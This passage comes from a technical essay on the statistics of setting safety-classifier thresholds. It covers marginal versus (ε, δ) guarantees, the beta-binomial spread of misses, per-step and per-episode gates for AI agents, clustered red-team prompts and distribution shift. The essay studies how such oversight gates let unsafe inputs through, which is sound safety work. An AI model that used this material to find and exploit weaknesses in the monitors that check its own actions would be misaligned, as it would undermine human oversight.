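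A one-sided tolerance limit has the same form as the classifier's threshold. Kirkpatrick defines a lower tolerance limit as the m-th smallest value in a sample and provides tables of sample sizes. His tables use a slightly different requirement, that the share inside the limits be within a distance d of the target p, so they guard against limits that are too cautious as well as too lax. A developer worried about false blocks might want the same requirement.

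Abraham Wald extended the method to populations with several measurements per item in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of general shape in 1947. Other work of the 1940s and early 1950s removed the assumption that the population is continuous, which is why tied scores cause no trouble today. Vovk explains how split calibration relates to this method. Once the developer has trained the classifier, each input has a single score, so the calibration scores are an ordinary sample of numbers. The set of scores at or above the k-th lowest is one of Wilks's tolerance regions.

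The older literature also distinguished the two guarantees. Vovk quotes the terminology of the statistician Donald Fraser, in which a marginally valid predictor is a "1 − ε expectation tolerance region" and an (ε, δ)-valid one is a 1 − δ tolerance region for a proportion 1 − ε. Amoukou and Brunel (2023), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction by Reweighting Nonconformity Scores*, argue that the (ε, δ) guarantee is the one that matters in practice.

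### The same rule in Neyman–Pearson classification

A separate group of statisticians reached the binomial rule through hypothesis testing. In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory, a test limits the probability of one kind of error and, within that limit, makes the other kind as rare as possible. Neyman–Pearson classification applies this to classifiers. It suits problems where one error is much worse than the other, as when telling a cancer patient that they are healthy is worse than telling a healthy patient that they have cancer. A safety classifier designed this way limits the probability of a miss and minimizes false blocks.

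Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give an algorithm they call "umbrella" because it works with any classifier that outputs a score. It splits the examples of the critical class in half, trains on one half together with the other class, and scores the remaining half. It then computes the binomial probability for each rank and picks the least restrictive rank at which the probability is at most δ. Their scores run in the opposite direction, so for 99 held-out examples at 5% and 5% the algorithm returns rank 98, the second-most extreme score, as in the running example. With the default equal split, a developer needs at least 118 unsafe examples in total.

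Their first simulation tested the usual practice. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with half the points from each class on average, and for each set chose the threshold at which the observed error in the critical class was just within 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. This agrees with the binomial formula, which predicts that with 500 examples and up to 25 observed misses, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in about 55% of draws. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

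The Neyman–Pearson work also closes a small gap in the conformal literature. Vovk proved his theorem for error rates over all classes together, and noted that he had not proved it for predictors calibrated on each class separately. The proposition behind the umbrella algorithm applies to a single class, and its proof requires only that the held-out examples be drawn independently from that class and be independent of the training data.

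### Methods for more complicated errors

The exact rule covers one threshold and one yes-or-no error. Other methods handle a wider range of problems, and several of them reduce to the exact rule in that case.

Park, Bastani, Matni and Lee constructed PAC prediction sets for deep neural networks in 2020. Each set is a list of possible labels that should contain the true one, and an error is a true label left off the list. The calibration parameter controls how long the lists are. A binomial rule can set that parameter just as it sets a blocking threshold.

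Risk-controlling prediction sets, introduced in 2021 by Bates, Angelopoulos, Lei, Malik and Jordan, allow errors that come in degrees, such as the share of a tumour that an image model fails to outline. The developer computes an upper confidence limit on the average loss at each setting, then starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it as long as the limit stays at or below ε. The probability of relaxing it too far is at most δ, however many settings the developer checks. This is because the true loss only increases as the setting is relaxed, so it crosses ε at one point. The developer goes too far only if the confidence limit is wrong at that point, which has probability at most δ.

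Hulsman shows that with the exact binomial limit and yes-or-no errors, this procedure selects the same threshold as the rule above. In the running example, the upper limit is acceptable at 4.7% with one calibration miss but too high at 6.2% with two. The developer therefore stops at the second-lowest score, which is also the threshold the rule above selects.

Learn then Test drops the requirement that the loss move in one direction. The developer lists candidate settings and tests, for each, the hypothesis that its loss exceeds ε. After correcting for the number of tests, the developer may deploy any setting whose hypothesis is rejected. This is useful for a system with two stages and two thresholds, where the candidates have no single order from cautious to lax. It also covers quantities such as the share of alarms that are false, which can rise or fall as the threshold moves. The correction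 requires more data. The simplest one divides δ by the number of candidates, so with 100 candidates at ε = δ = 5%, the minimum rises from 59 unsafe examples to 149. The correction is unnecessary for a single threshold whose loss moves in one direction.

### Conformal risk control bounds an average

The names are similar, but conformal risk control gives a marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss on a new input, averaged over calibration draws. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the method picks the least cautious setting at which

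(total calibration loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

When the loss counts misses, the running example allows up to four, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%, and the method picks the fifth-lowest score, as ordinary split calibration does. The method is useful because it also handles losses that vary in degree, for which ranks are not enough.

One of their experiments also shows the limits of an average. They calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut on 1,000 images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels, and tested it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the miss rates were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the finite test sets, but if many hospitals each calibrated the model once, a similar share of them would exceed the target.

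"Conformal Risk Control" describes its method as far more sample-efficient than risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test. The method's average loss approaches the target ε at a rate of 1/n, against 1/√n for the other two. On the polyp data, it came 50% closer to the target than those methods did with δ set to 50%. But this comparison is based on how close the average loss is to ε, and methods that offer confidence are designed to stay below ε. The paper notes that the high-probability bound can be attractive to someone who needs to be below the target. For plain misses, the difference at δ = 50% can disappear, as in the running example, where the exact rule and conformal risk control both select the fifth-lowest score.

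### Does confidence require 1/ε² examples?

Luo and colleagues make the stronger claim that conformal calibration requires a number of unsafe examples of order 1/ε, while the standard PAC analysis requires order 1/ε². If the (ε, δ) guarantee itself required order 1/ε², it would be unattainable for most safety classifiers. At a tolerated miss rate of 0.1%, it would require around a thousand times as many examples as the marginal guarantee.

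Their argument uses Hoeffding's inequality. To show that a given threshold has a true miss rate of at most ε, they require the observed miss rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to be at most ε. Even with no observed misses, this means

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²),

which is 600 examples at ε = δ = 5%. They add that the inequality is already the tightest possible up to constants, and that even checking a single fixed threshold therefore takes order 1/ε² examples.

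The (ε, δ) guarantee needs fewer examples than the calculation from Hoeffding's inequality gives. The calculation is correct, but the inequality is far from tight for errors this rare. Suppose a classifier with a fixed threshold catches all of 59 unsafe examples. If its true miss rate were above 5%, the probability of this would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So 59 examples can be enough to verify a threshold at 95% confidence, and the exact rule shows that 59 are also enough to choose one. When the true miss rate is near ε, the variance is about ε rather than 1/4, so the number of examples needed to rule out a rate above ε grows as 1/ε.

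The table gives the smallest sample size at which each bound allows a threshold that doesn't block every input, at δ = 5%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz row uses the two-sided bound.

| Bound | ε = 5% | ε = 1% | ε = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Vovk's sharper formula | 189 | 944 | 9,439 |
| Hoeffding | 600 | about 15,000 | about 1.5 million |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 738 | about 18,400 | about 1.8 million |

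The second row uses a formula that Vovk gives alongside the Hoeffding form. It puts the upper limit on the true miss rate of a threshold calibrated at level ε at

ε + √(2ε ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

The developer calibrates at a level low enough to keep the whole expression within the tolerated miss rate. This formula needs about three times as many examples as the exact rule, but the number grows at the correct rate, 1/ε. A formula of order 1/ε was therefore available almost a decade before the claim. Tong and colleagues had also criticised earlier Neyman–Pearson methods because their general-purpose inequalities required too much data or produced overly cautious classifiers, so they used exact probabilities instead.

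Luo and colleagues are right on a narrower point, that a system that catches all 30 of 30 unsafe examples has not been shown with high confidence to meet a 5% miss rate. By the exact calculation, 30 successes give only 79% confidence. Thirty examples are enough for a marginal guarantee but too few for a (5%, 5%) one, which needs about three times as many examples as the marginal guarantee. Their formula implies about thirty times as many.

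That factor of three applies to the smallest usable sample, where the threshold is the lowest unsafe score and false blocks are at their worst. To avoid blocking many more safe inputs than necessary, a developer may want an average miss rate of at least nine tenths of ε. Achieving this with 95% confidence takes roughly 5,000 unsafe examples at ε = 5% and 27,000 at ε = 1%. These numbers also grow as 1/ε, but they are far above the 19 and 99 at which the marginal rule already meets its target exactly. For a developer with a few hundred unsafe examples, the main drawback of requiring confidence is therefore the extra false blocks, and their number depends on how well the classifier separates safe inputs from unsafe ones.

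## Theory of misses across many screened inputs

With a marginal guarantee at ε, the classifier misses each unsafe input with probability at most ε. Expected values add up even when the misses depend on one another, so N unsafe inputs lead to at most Nε misses on average. At ε = 5% and N = 1,000, this bound is 50 misses.

This average is taken over calibration draws as well as inputs, so the result in a single deployment can be far from it. When the threshold is set by rank, the number of misses varies much more than it would over 1,000 independent checks.

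### The beta-binomial distribution

Let M be the number of misses among the next N unsafe inputs. We can find its distribution by sorting the N new scores together with the n calibration scores. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, all C(n + N, N) arrangements of new and calibration scores are equally likely, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Exactly j misses occur when j new scores lie below the threshold, which is the k-th calibration score. Those j scores can mix with the k − 1 lower calibration scores in C(k − 1 + j, j) ways. The other N − j new scores can mix with the n − k higher calibration scores in C(n − k + N − j, N − j) ways. Therefore

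P(M = j) = C(k − 1 + j, j) × C(n − k + N − j, N − j) / C(n + N, N).

This is the beta-binomial distribution. For i.i.d. data, we can also derive it by drawing the true miss rate R from its Beta distribution, then letting each unsafe input through independently with probability R. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) emphasises that the counting argument needs only exchangeability.

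His proof rests on a simple rule for the next input. Suppose N unsafe inputs have arrived and the classifier has missed j of them. The next score is equally likely to fall into any of the n + N + 1 gaps between the earlier scores, and k + j of those gaps lie below the threshold. The probability of another miss is therefore

(k + j)/(n + N + 1).

In the running example, the probability of missing the next unsafe input starts at 5/100. It rises to 6/101, or 5.9%, after one miss, and falls slightly, to 5/101, after one catch. If the classifier has missed 10 of the first 20 unsafe inputs, the probability is 15/120, or 12.5%. The threshold and its true miss rate stay the same, but observed misses are evidence that the calibration draw was unlucky.

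### Why a small correlation matters

By this rule, the probability of missing both of two given inputs is k/(n + 1) × (k + 1)/(n + 2), slightly more than the square of k/(n + 1). The correlation between the two misses is 1/(n + 2) for every rank, or about 1% with 99 calibration examples.

A correlation of 1% sounds negligible, but 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs and each pair contributes to the variance of the count. With m = k/(n + 1), the variance is

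N m(1 − m) × [1 + (N − 1)/(n + 2)].

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent misses, and the bracket is the factor by which sharing a threshold increases it. This factor reaches 2 when N is about as large as the calibration set. The table applies the formula to the running example, with n = 99 and k = 5.

| Unsafe inputs (N) | Average misses | Standard deviation, independent misses | Standard deviation, shared threshold |
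|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 218 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 218 | 21,700 |

If misses were independent, the standard deviation of the number of misses would shrink relative to the average as inputs accumulate, but with a shared threshold it stays above 43% of the average for any number of inputs. At N = 1,000, the random draw of the calibration set accounts for about 91% of the variance, and only a larger calibration set can reduce that part.

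Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) point out in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* that if there is only one calibration example and its score is the threshold, every number of misses from 0 to N is equally probable, even when N is a million.

The large standard deviation reflects what a developer doesn't know before deployment. Once the threshold is fixed, misses on i.i.d. inputs are independent given R, so the count stays fairly close to N × R. In the earlier example, team A would see about 20 misses per 1,000 unsafe inputs, give or take 4, and team E about 90, give or take 9.

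### More clean runs and more disasters

A shared threshold makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. The next table shows the distribution of the count for N = 1,000 in the running example.

| Misses among 1,000 unsafe inputs | Shared threshold | Independent misses at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 6.7% | about 0.0001% |
| 21 to 39 | 30% | 6% |
| 40 to 60 | 35% | 87% |
| 61 to 100 | 26% | 7% |
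| more than 100 | 2.9% | practically none |

A developer who assumed independence would regard 100 misses as impossible, although about one deployment in 35 has more than that.

The effect is already visible at N = 20. The classifier misses nothing when the k lowest scores in the pool all belong to calibration examples, which has probability

n/(n + N) × (n − 1)/(n + N − 1) × … ,

with k factors in all. For k = 5 and N = 20 this is 39%, against 0.95²⁰, or 36%, for independent misses. The chance of four or more misses is also higher, at 2.7% against 1.6%.

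The union bound uses only the individual probabilities. Under it, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, here 20 × 5% = 100%. It therefore guarantees only that the probability of no misses is at least 0, which is true but useless when the actual probability is 39%.

### Requiring no miss at all

In some applications a single miss is a disaster, for example when an agent can transfer money irreversibly. The best threshold by rank is then the lowest calibration score, k = 1, and the formula for a clean run reduces to

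P(M = 0) = n/(n + N).

With 99 calibration examples, the chance of missing none of 1,000 unsafe inputs is 99/1,099, or 9%. If misses were independent at the same average rate of 1%, the chance would be about 0.004%. The 99 examples give at least a 95% chance of no misses for at most five unsafe inputs.

To keep the probability of at least one miss at or below q, the formula requires n ≥ N(1 − q)/q calibration examples, where N is the number of unsafe inputs that will arrive. For q = 5%, this is 19 calibration examples per unsafe input, or 19,000 for N = 1,000.

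The union bound here requires N/(n + 1) ≤ q, which gives 19,999 examples, only about 5% more than the exact formula. When the bound's sum is as small as 5%, two or more misses are rare, so it double-counts very little. The bound was useless in the example with k = 5 because its sum had reached 100%. Gazin and colleagues trace a correction of this type to a 2013 paper by Vovk.

Deriving the bound from an (ε, δ) guarantee requires many more examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate is at most ε, in which case a run is clean with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴺ. The overall chance of a clean run is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε)ᴺ. For N = 1, this is the conversion to a marginal guarantee that Hulsman gives for arbitrary procedures. For N = 1,000 and a 95% chance of a clean run, even the best choice of δ, about 0.9%, requires about 111,500 examples. The bound is loose because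 it treats every draw in the bad 0.9% as certain to produce a miss and every other draw as if R were as high as ε, when most thresholds at k = 1 have a much lower R.

The (ε, δ) guarantee suits a developer who wants 95% confidence that the deployed threshold itself has at least a 95% chance of missing nothing. This is stricter than the 95% in the exact formula, which is an average over calibration draws. Some of those draws give thresholds with a much lower chance of missing nothing. To meet the stricter requirement, the deployed threshold's true miss rate must be at most 0.0051%, and the binomial rule requires about 58,400 examples.

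Promising no misses would also cause many more false blocks. For the best classifier in the earlier table of false-block rates, the rate would rise from 0.9% at a miss rate of 5% to about 45% at a miss rate of 1 in 19,001, the average for n = 19,000 and k = 1. With that many false blocks, most products could not rely on the threshold alone.

### Setting the threshold for the next N inputs

Between an average and a clean run lies a common kind of target, such as at most 50 misses among the next 1,000 unsafe inputs, with 95% probability. The beta-binomial distribution gives the rank for this directly. The developer uses the largest k for which

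P(M ≤ εN) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) includes this rule in a method called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The probability is taken over both the calibration draw and the N inputs. The table gives the chance of exceeding the limit with 99 calibration examples and ε = 5%. In the last row, the limit applies to the true miss rate.

| Unsafe inputs (N) | Misses allowed | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 5 |
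|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.7% | 7.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.5% | 6.1% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7% | 4.2% | 44% |
| unlimited | 5% of inputs | 0.6% | 3.9% | 44% |

At δ = 5%, the developer can use rank 2 for 1,000 inputs but must use rank 1 for 100. Over a short run, the share of misses can exceed 5% by chance even if the true miss rate is well below it, and the threshold has to allow for that. More calibration data doesn't remove this variation. Even a developer who could set the true miss rate exactly would have to set it at about 2.6% or lower to have a 95% chance of at most five misses in 100. As N grows, this variation shrinks and Zwart's rule approaches the (ε, δ) rule.

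The rule applies to one run of N inputs. If the developer keeps the threshold for a second run, its probability of success is the same in advance, but the two results are not independent. A deployment that exceeds its limit in the first 1,000 inputs probably has a bad threshold and will probably exceed the limit again. If the chance of exceeding the limit is 5% per month, most customers will therefore exceed it in fewer than one month in twenty, and a few will exceed it in most months.

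The formula in Zwart's paper for the required number of catches is (1 − ε)N rounded down, plus one, which is one too many when (1 − ε)N is a whole number. For N = 20 and ε = 5%, it gives 20 catches instead of 19. No rank can achieve 20 catches with 95% probability from 99 examples, so a program that uses the formula would report an achievable target as impossible. The paper's table of violation rates uses the correct count.

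Marques F. uses the same theory to choose the size of the calibration set rather than the rank. The set must be large enough that, with a chosen probability, the long-run error rate lies within a given distance of its target on either side. For a 5% target and 95% probability, this requires 1,806 examples for a distance of one percentage point and 7,278 for half a point. The two-sided requirement suits a developer who wants to avoid excess false blocks as well as excess misses.

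The table compares four targets for the next 1,000 unsafe inputs.

| Target | Rule | Rank with 99 examples | Fewest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 misses on average | marginal | 5 | 19 |
| True miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | (ε, δ) | 2 | 59 |
| At most 50 misses, with 95% probability | finite-window | 2 | 59 |
| No miss, with 95% probability | lowest score, n/(n + N) | none | 19,000 |

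The marginal guarantee is enough for someone who is responsible for the total number of misses across many separately calibrated deployments, because good and bad calibration draws offset each other. An operator with one threshold and a long stream of inputs needs the (ε, δ) guarantee, since the share of misses will settle at that threshold's R. The finite-window rule is the one to use for a few dozen inputs, but for 1,000 it hardly differs from the (ε, δ) guarantee. If a single miss is unacceptable, the developer should work with n/(n + N) directly, and the calibration set will usually be too small.

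### Episodes of several steps

An AI agent that sends emails or moves money proposes a series of actions in each episode. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives two certificates for a gate that checks up to H proposed actions per episode. An episode is unsafe if the gate lets through at least one unsafe action. Both certificates are marginal, so Ray's δ is the tolerated probability of an unsafe episode, averaged over calibration draws. This δ is the q of the no-miss calculation applied to one episode, not the δ in the (ε, δ) guarantee.

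For the per-step certificate, the developer calibrates on individual unsafe actions at level q/H. By the union bound, the chance of a miss anywhere in the episode is at most q. With H = 10 and q = 5%, each step's level is 0.5%, which requires at least 199 unsafe calibration examples. If all ten actions are unsafe and jointly exchangeable with 199 calibration examples, the exact chance of at least one miss is 10/209, or about 4.8%, so dividing by H is only slightly conservative here.

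When the steps resemble one another, the threshold is lower than it needs to be and blocks more safe actions than necessary. Suppose an agent proposes the same unsafe payment ten times and the classifier gives it the same score each time. The gate then misses all ten or none, and the chance of an unsafe episode is 0.5%, a tenth of what the developer was willing to accept.

Ray's other certificate avoids this by calibrating on whole episodes. Each calibration episode gets one score, the lowest among its unsafe actions, because the gate misses an unsafe action in the episode exactly when that score falls below the threshold. The developer then applies the usual marginal rule to the episode scores at level q, without dividing by H, so 19 episodes are enough for q = 5%.

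If each of the 19 episodes contains ten unsafe actions, the developer has labelled 190 actions, almost as many as the 199 needed for the per-step certificate. When the scores within an episode are independent, the two thresholds are also about the same, because the lowest of ten scores is much lower than a typical one. Calibrating on whole episodes helps when the scores within an episode are similar. However, it requires whole episodes to be exchangeable with later ones, while the per-step certificate requires this only of individual unsafe actions.

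The episode version is also too easy to satisfy when few episodes contain unsafe actions. Ray's definition gives an episode without unsafe actions an infinite score, since no threshold could make it unsafe. If only 1% of episodes contain an unsafe action, a gate that blocks nothing has an unsafe-episode rate of 1% and meets a 5% target. The same base-rate problem made a bound on the overall error rate useless for single inputs, and it has the same remedy. The developer should calibrate only on episodes with at least one unsafe action, so that q limits the share of those episodes in which the gate lets an unsafe action through. The per-step certificate doesn't have this problem, because it uses only unsafe actions and its proof allows every step to be unsafe.

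Both certificates can fail if the gate changes the agent's behaviour. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a blocked action, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. A developer can't determine which of the two is in use from recordings made without the gate.

The earlier results also apply to whole episodes in place of inputs. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest score among 99 calibration episodes, 1,000 later episodes of the same kind would include 50 unsafe ones on average, with a standard deviation of 23. To be 95% confident that the deployed threshold keeps the rate of unsafe episodes at 5% or below, the developer can apply the binomial rule to the episode scores, which requires at least 59 calibration episodes.

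### Other tests that share a calibration set

Statisticians met the same dependence in outlier detection, where a program compares each new item with a reference sample. The comparison produces a conformal p-value, which in the notation used here is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score)/(n + 1).

When the reference sample consists of unsafe examples, a small p-value means that the input looks unlike them. If there are no ties, the classifier lets an input through exactly when its p-value is at most k/(n + 1), so a miss is an unsafe input with a p-value that small.

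Bates and colleagues prove that if two items come from the same source as the calibration set, applying the same function to both p-values gives results with a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). The correlation between misses is a special case. They also show that this dependence raises the false-alarm rate of Fisher's combination test, which assumes independent p-values and merges them into one test of whether a batch contains any outliers. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, with large samples and a batch three times the size of the calibration set, the actual rate is 20.5%. As the batch grows further relative to the calibration set, the rate approaches 50%. These rates are averages over calibration draws. At the threefold batch size, the worst tenth of draws give a false-alarm rate of about 72% or more.

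The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries among the items it flags. It remains valid here because the p-values are positively dependent, but its guarantee is an average over calibration draws. To get a guarantee for the calibration set in use, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they are valid for that set. Given the set, the p-values are also independent, so standard tests that assume independence apply. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 10%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

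Gazin and colleagues derive the joint distribution of all N p-values and describe it with a Pólya urn. The urn starts with one ball for each of the n + 1 possible values. Each draw gives the next p-value, and the ball goes back with another of the same value, so that value becomes more likely to come up again. Merging the k lowest values into "miss" and the others into "catch" gives Marques F.'s rule for the next input.

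The joint distribution matters to a developer who moves the threshold after looking at the new scores. Gazin and colleagues prove a bound on the share of errors that holds at every threshold simultaneously. With 99 calibration examples and 1,000 unsafe inputs, there is a 95% probability that the share of misses exceeds k/(n + 1) by at most 15.1 percentage points at every rank k. At rank 5, this limits the share to 20.1%. A developer who fixed rank 5 beforehand could rely on a limit of 9.2%, or 92 misses, so allowing for later changes to the threshold makes the guarantee much weaker in small samples.

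### Recalibrating after every input

All of this dependence comes from keeping one calibration set fixed. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes an online mode in which each input's true label becomes known before the next input arrives, and the labeled input then joins the data. Successive errors are then independent, even though the predictions use heavily overlapping data. Shafer and Vovk consider this the most important novelty of conformal prediction.

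For a safety classifier, the online mode would mean adding every unsafe input's score to the calibration set and recomputing the threshold each time. In the running example, the set grows from 99 to 100 scores after the first unsafe input, and the threshold is still the fifth-lowest score. If the classifier missed that input, the threshold drops to the higher of the new score and the old fourth-lowest score. If the classifier caught it, the threshold doesn't change. In both cases, the probability of missing the next unsafe input is 5/101. With the fixed threshold, it was 6/101 after a miss and 5/101 after a catch.

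Misses are independent because, for exchangeable scores, the rank of the newest score among all scores so far doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones, and that rank alone determines whether the classifier misses an input. Over 1,000 unsafe inputs, the standard deviation of the number of misses is then about 7 instead of 23. A bad initial draw does less harm because the misses it causes lower the threshold. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* adds that if random numbers settle ties and rounding, the probability of an error on each input is exactly ε, and the ordinary version never makes more errors than this randomised one.

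The online mode needs the label of every unsafe input, including those that got through. Safety teams usually review what the classifier blocked and rarely learn what it missed. Adding only the caught inputs to the calibration set raises the threshold, so more unsafe inputs get through. Suppose the developer in the running example adds 100 caught unsafe inputs to the original 99 examples and recalibrates at 5%. The rank rises from 5 to 10, and all the new scores lie at or above the old threshold, so the new threshold is higher. The average true miss rate rises from 5% to about 7.4%, and each further round would raise it again.

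## Assumptions behind the two guarantees

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that later unsafe inputs resemble the calibration examples. The two guarantees require different kinds of resemblance, and each can fail in ways that don't show up in the calibration scores.

### What each guarantee needs

The marginal guarantee requires each new unsafe input to be exchangeable with the n calibration examples, but later inputs may depend on one another.

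The (ε, δ) rule depends on the number of calibration examples that fall in the lowest-scoring fraction ε of unsafe inputs. This number is binomial if the calibration examples are i.i.d. Later inputs matter only through their distribution, which defines that fraction. Each must have the same distribution as the calibration examples and be independent of the calibration set, but later inputs may depend on one another.

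Dependence among later inputs changes how the number of misses varies. Suppose a driver-warning system misses every dangerous moment in one driving scene in twenty and none in the others, so its true miss rate is 5%. If 20 dangerous moments come from 20 different scenes, the number of misses is binomial with a mean of one. If all 20 come from a single scene, the mean is still one, but the system misses either none of them or all 20.

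| Statement | Calibration examples | Later unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each input has a miss probability of at most ε | exchangeable together with any one later input | may depend on one another |
| R is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | i.i.d. | same source, independent of the calibration set, may depend on one another |
| The number of misses is beta-binomial | exchangeable together with all later inputs | exchangeable together with the calibration examples |

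The last row doesn't require i.i.d. data, because Marques F.'s counting argument needs only exchangeability.

Luo and colleagues describe a wider gap between the two guarantees because they define the PAC guarantee as a statement about a whole sequence of independent failures. That definition requires all calibration and test data to be i.i.d., so their PAC guarantee doesn't apply when the test snippets all come from one driving scene. The (ε, δ) rule requires only that the calibration snippets are i.i.d. and that each test snippet, taken alone, has the same distribution. Their data meet both conditions, since the calibration snippets come from different, randomly chosen scenes. The rule therefore gives the developer 95% confidence that the threshold misses at most 5% of dangerous snippets over all scenes, though not in any particular scene.

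The marginal guarantee always holds, but only as an average over calibration draws, while the PAC guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration draw.

New inputs may not be independent of the calibration set when a developer calibrates on a continuous recording and deploys immediately afterwards. Ramos and colleagues analyze a case in which each score depends on the one before. The error rate on the next input then depends on where the recording ended, but this effect fades quickly as the gap between calibration and use grows.

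### Calibration examples that come in families

Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, often find one prompt that works and then write variants of it. A set of 99 unsafe prompts may therefore contain far fewer than 99 independent examples.

Ramos and colleagues give the exact result for the extreme case, in which b independent families each contribute m practically identical scores. The k-th lowest score then belongs to the family ranked k/m, rounded up. The true miss rate therefore has the same Beta distribution as it would with b independent examples and the threshold at that rank. The table applies this result to 99 examples, assuming that later inputs come from new families.

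| Make-up of the 99 examples | Rank 5: average miss rate | Rank 5: R above 5% | Rank 5: R above 10% | Rank 2: R above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 unrelated prompts | 5% | 44% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 33 families of 3 | 5.9% | 50% | 14% | 18% |
| 9 families of 11 | 10% | 63% | 39% | 63% |

Both guarantees fail in the last two rows. The marginal guarantee fails because every calibration example has near-copies in the calibration set and a new input has none, so the n + 1 items are not exchangeable. The calibration-conditional guarantee needs at least 59 independent examples to give 95% confidence in a 5% limit, so no rank achieves this with 33 families.

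Real variants are similar but not identical. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, gives an approximate formula for this case, which is accurate when there are many families:

variance of R ≈ ε(1 − ε)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here ρ measures how strongly two members of a family tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. With families of three and ρ = 0.5, the bracket is 2, so 99 examples give about as much precision as 50 independent ones. If families differ in size, m becomes an average that gives larger families more weight. For example, if a red team writes 50 separate prompts and one family of 49 variants, the plain average is about two prompts per family, but the weighted average is about 25. At ρ = 0.5, these 99 prompts give about as much precision as eight independent ones.

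The correlation between the scores can't be used in place of ρ. Noonan constructs pairs whose scores are uncorrelated but whose positions relative to a 90% cutoff have a correlation of 4/9, which increases the variance by 44%. The value of ρ also depends on the cutoff. Noonan tested this on news sentences by drawing whole documents until the sample had about 1,000 sentences. The sample was equivalent to about 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median and about 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. In this collection, families reduced the effective sample size less at the extreme cutoffs that safety classifiers use, but Noonan warns that this may not hold for other data.

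One recent study found no effect of families, but its test was weak. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) calibrated a checker of passport-style photographs on 760 to 1,020 images, with a median of 14 to 15 per person. Calibrating on only three images of each person, at most 165 in all, gave 92% coverage of the non-compliant photographs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a random sample of the same size gave the same figures. But 165 images drawn at random from about 55 people also contain three per person on average, so the two samples were clustered to nearly the same degree.

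A developer with only 99 examples can't estimate ρ reliably, because only about five of them lie near the threshold. Noonan stresses that the usual formula doesn't give a valid guarantee when the effective sample size is estimated. He gives a bound that needs no estimate and allows any dependence within families. When families are the same size, it is the Hoeffding bound with the number of families in place of n, so at ε = δ = 5% it requires about 600 families.

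Keeping one randomly chosen example from each family is simpler and needs far fewer families. The kept examples are independent, so the exact binomial rule applies with n equal to the number of families, and 59 families are enough. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this method and a version that repeats the random choice.

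*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) keeps all the examples and restores the marginal guarantee by weighting them. With b families, each family gets a weight of 1/(b + 1), shared equally among its members, and the new input gets the remaining 1/(b + 1). The threshold is the highest score at which the weight below it, plus the new input's weight, is at most ε. With 33 families of three, each example weighs 1/102 and the new input weighs 1/34. If ε is 5%, at most two examples can score below the threshold, so the threshold is the third-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

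These two methods give every family equal weight, which changes the guarantee if large families are easier or harder to catch than small ones. In a data set of reasoning steps that Noonan examined, the same cutoff covered 89.1% of the steps when each step had equal weight, but 84.1% when each question had equal weight.

### Later inputs from a different source

More families reduce the harm from clustering, but more data doesn't correct a change of source. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists three common causes of such a change: the developer hand-picks difficult calibration items, the developer updates the agent after calibration, or users choose their queries after seeing the calibration set.

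Suppose that unsafe scores follow a bell curve and fall by 0.3 standard deviations after deployment. A threshold with a true miss rate of 5% on the old inputs then misses 8.9% of the new ones. With 99 examples and the threshold at rank 2, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% rises from 3.9% to about 27%. With 9,999 examples and the threshold at rank 464, the true miss rate is practically certain to exceed 5%. The larger calibration set allowed the developer to choose a threshold with a miss rate closer to 5% on the old inputs, which left less margin for the shift.

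If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration examples can correct for it. Otherwise the usual remedy is to recalibrate on new data.

The calibration set may also be unrepresentative from the start, for example if it contains only the unsafe inputs that somebody noticed. Nobody can detect this from the scores alone. Noonan describes two populations that look identical after selection, although a cutoff that covers 90% of the first covers only 81.9% of the second.

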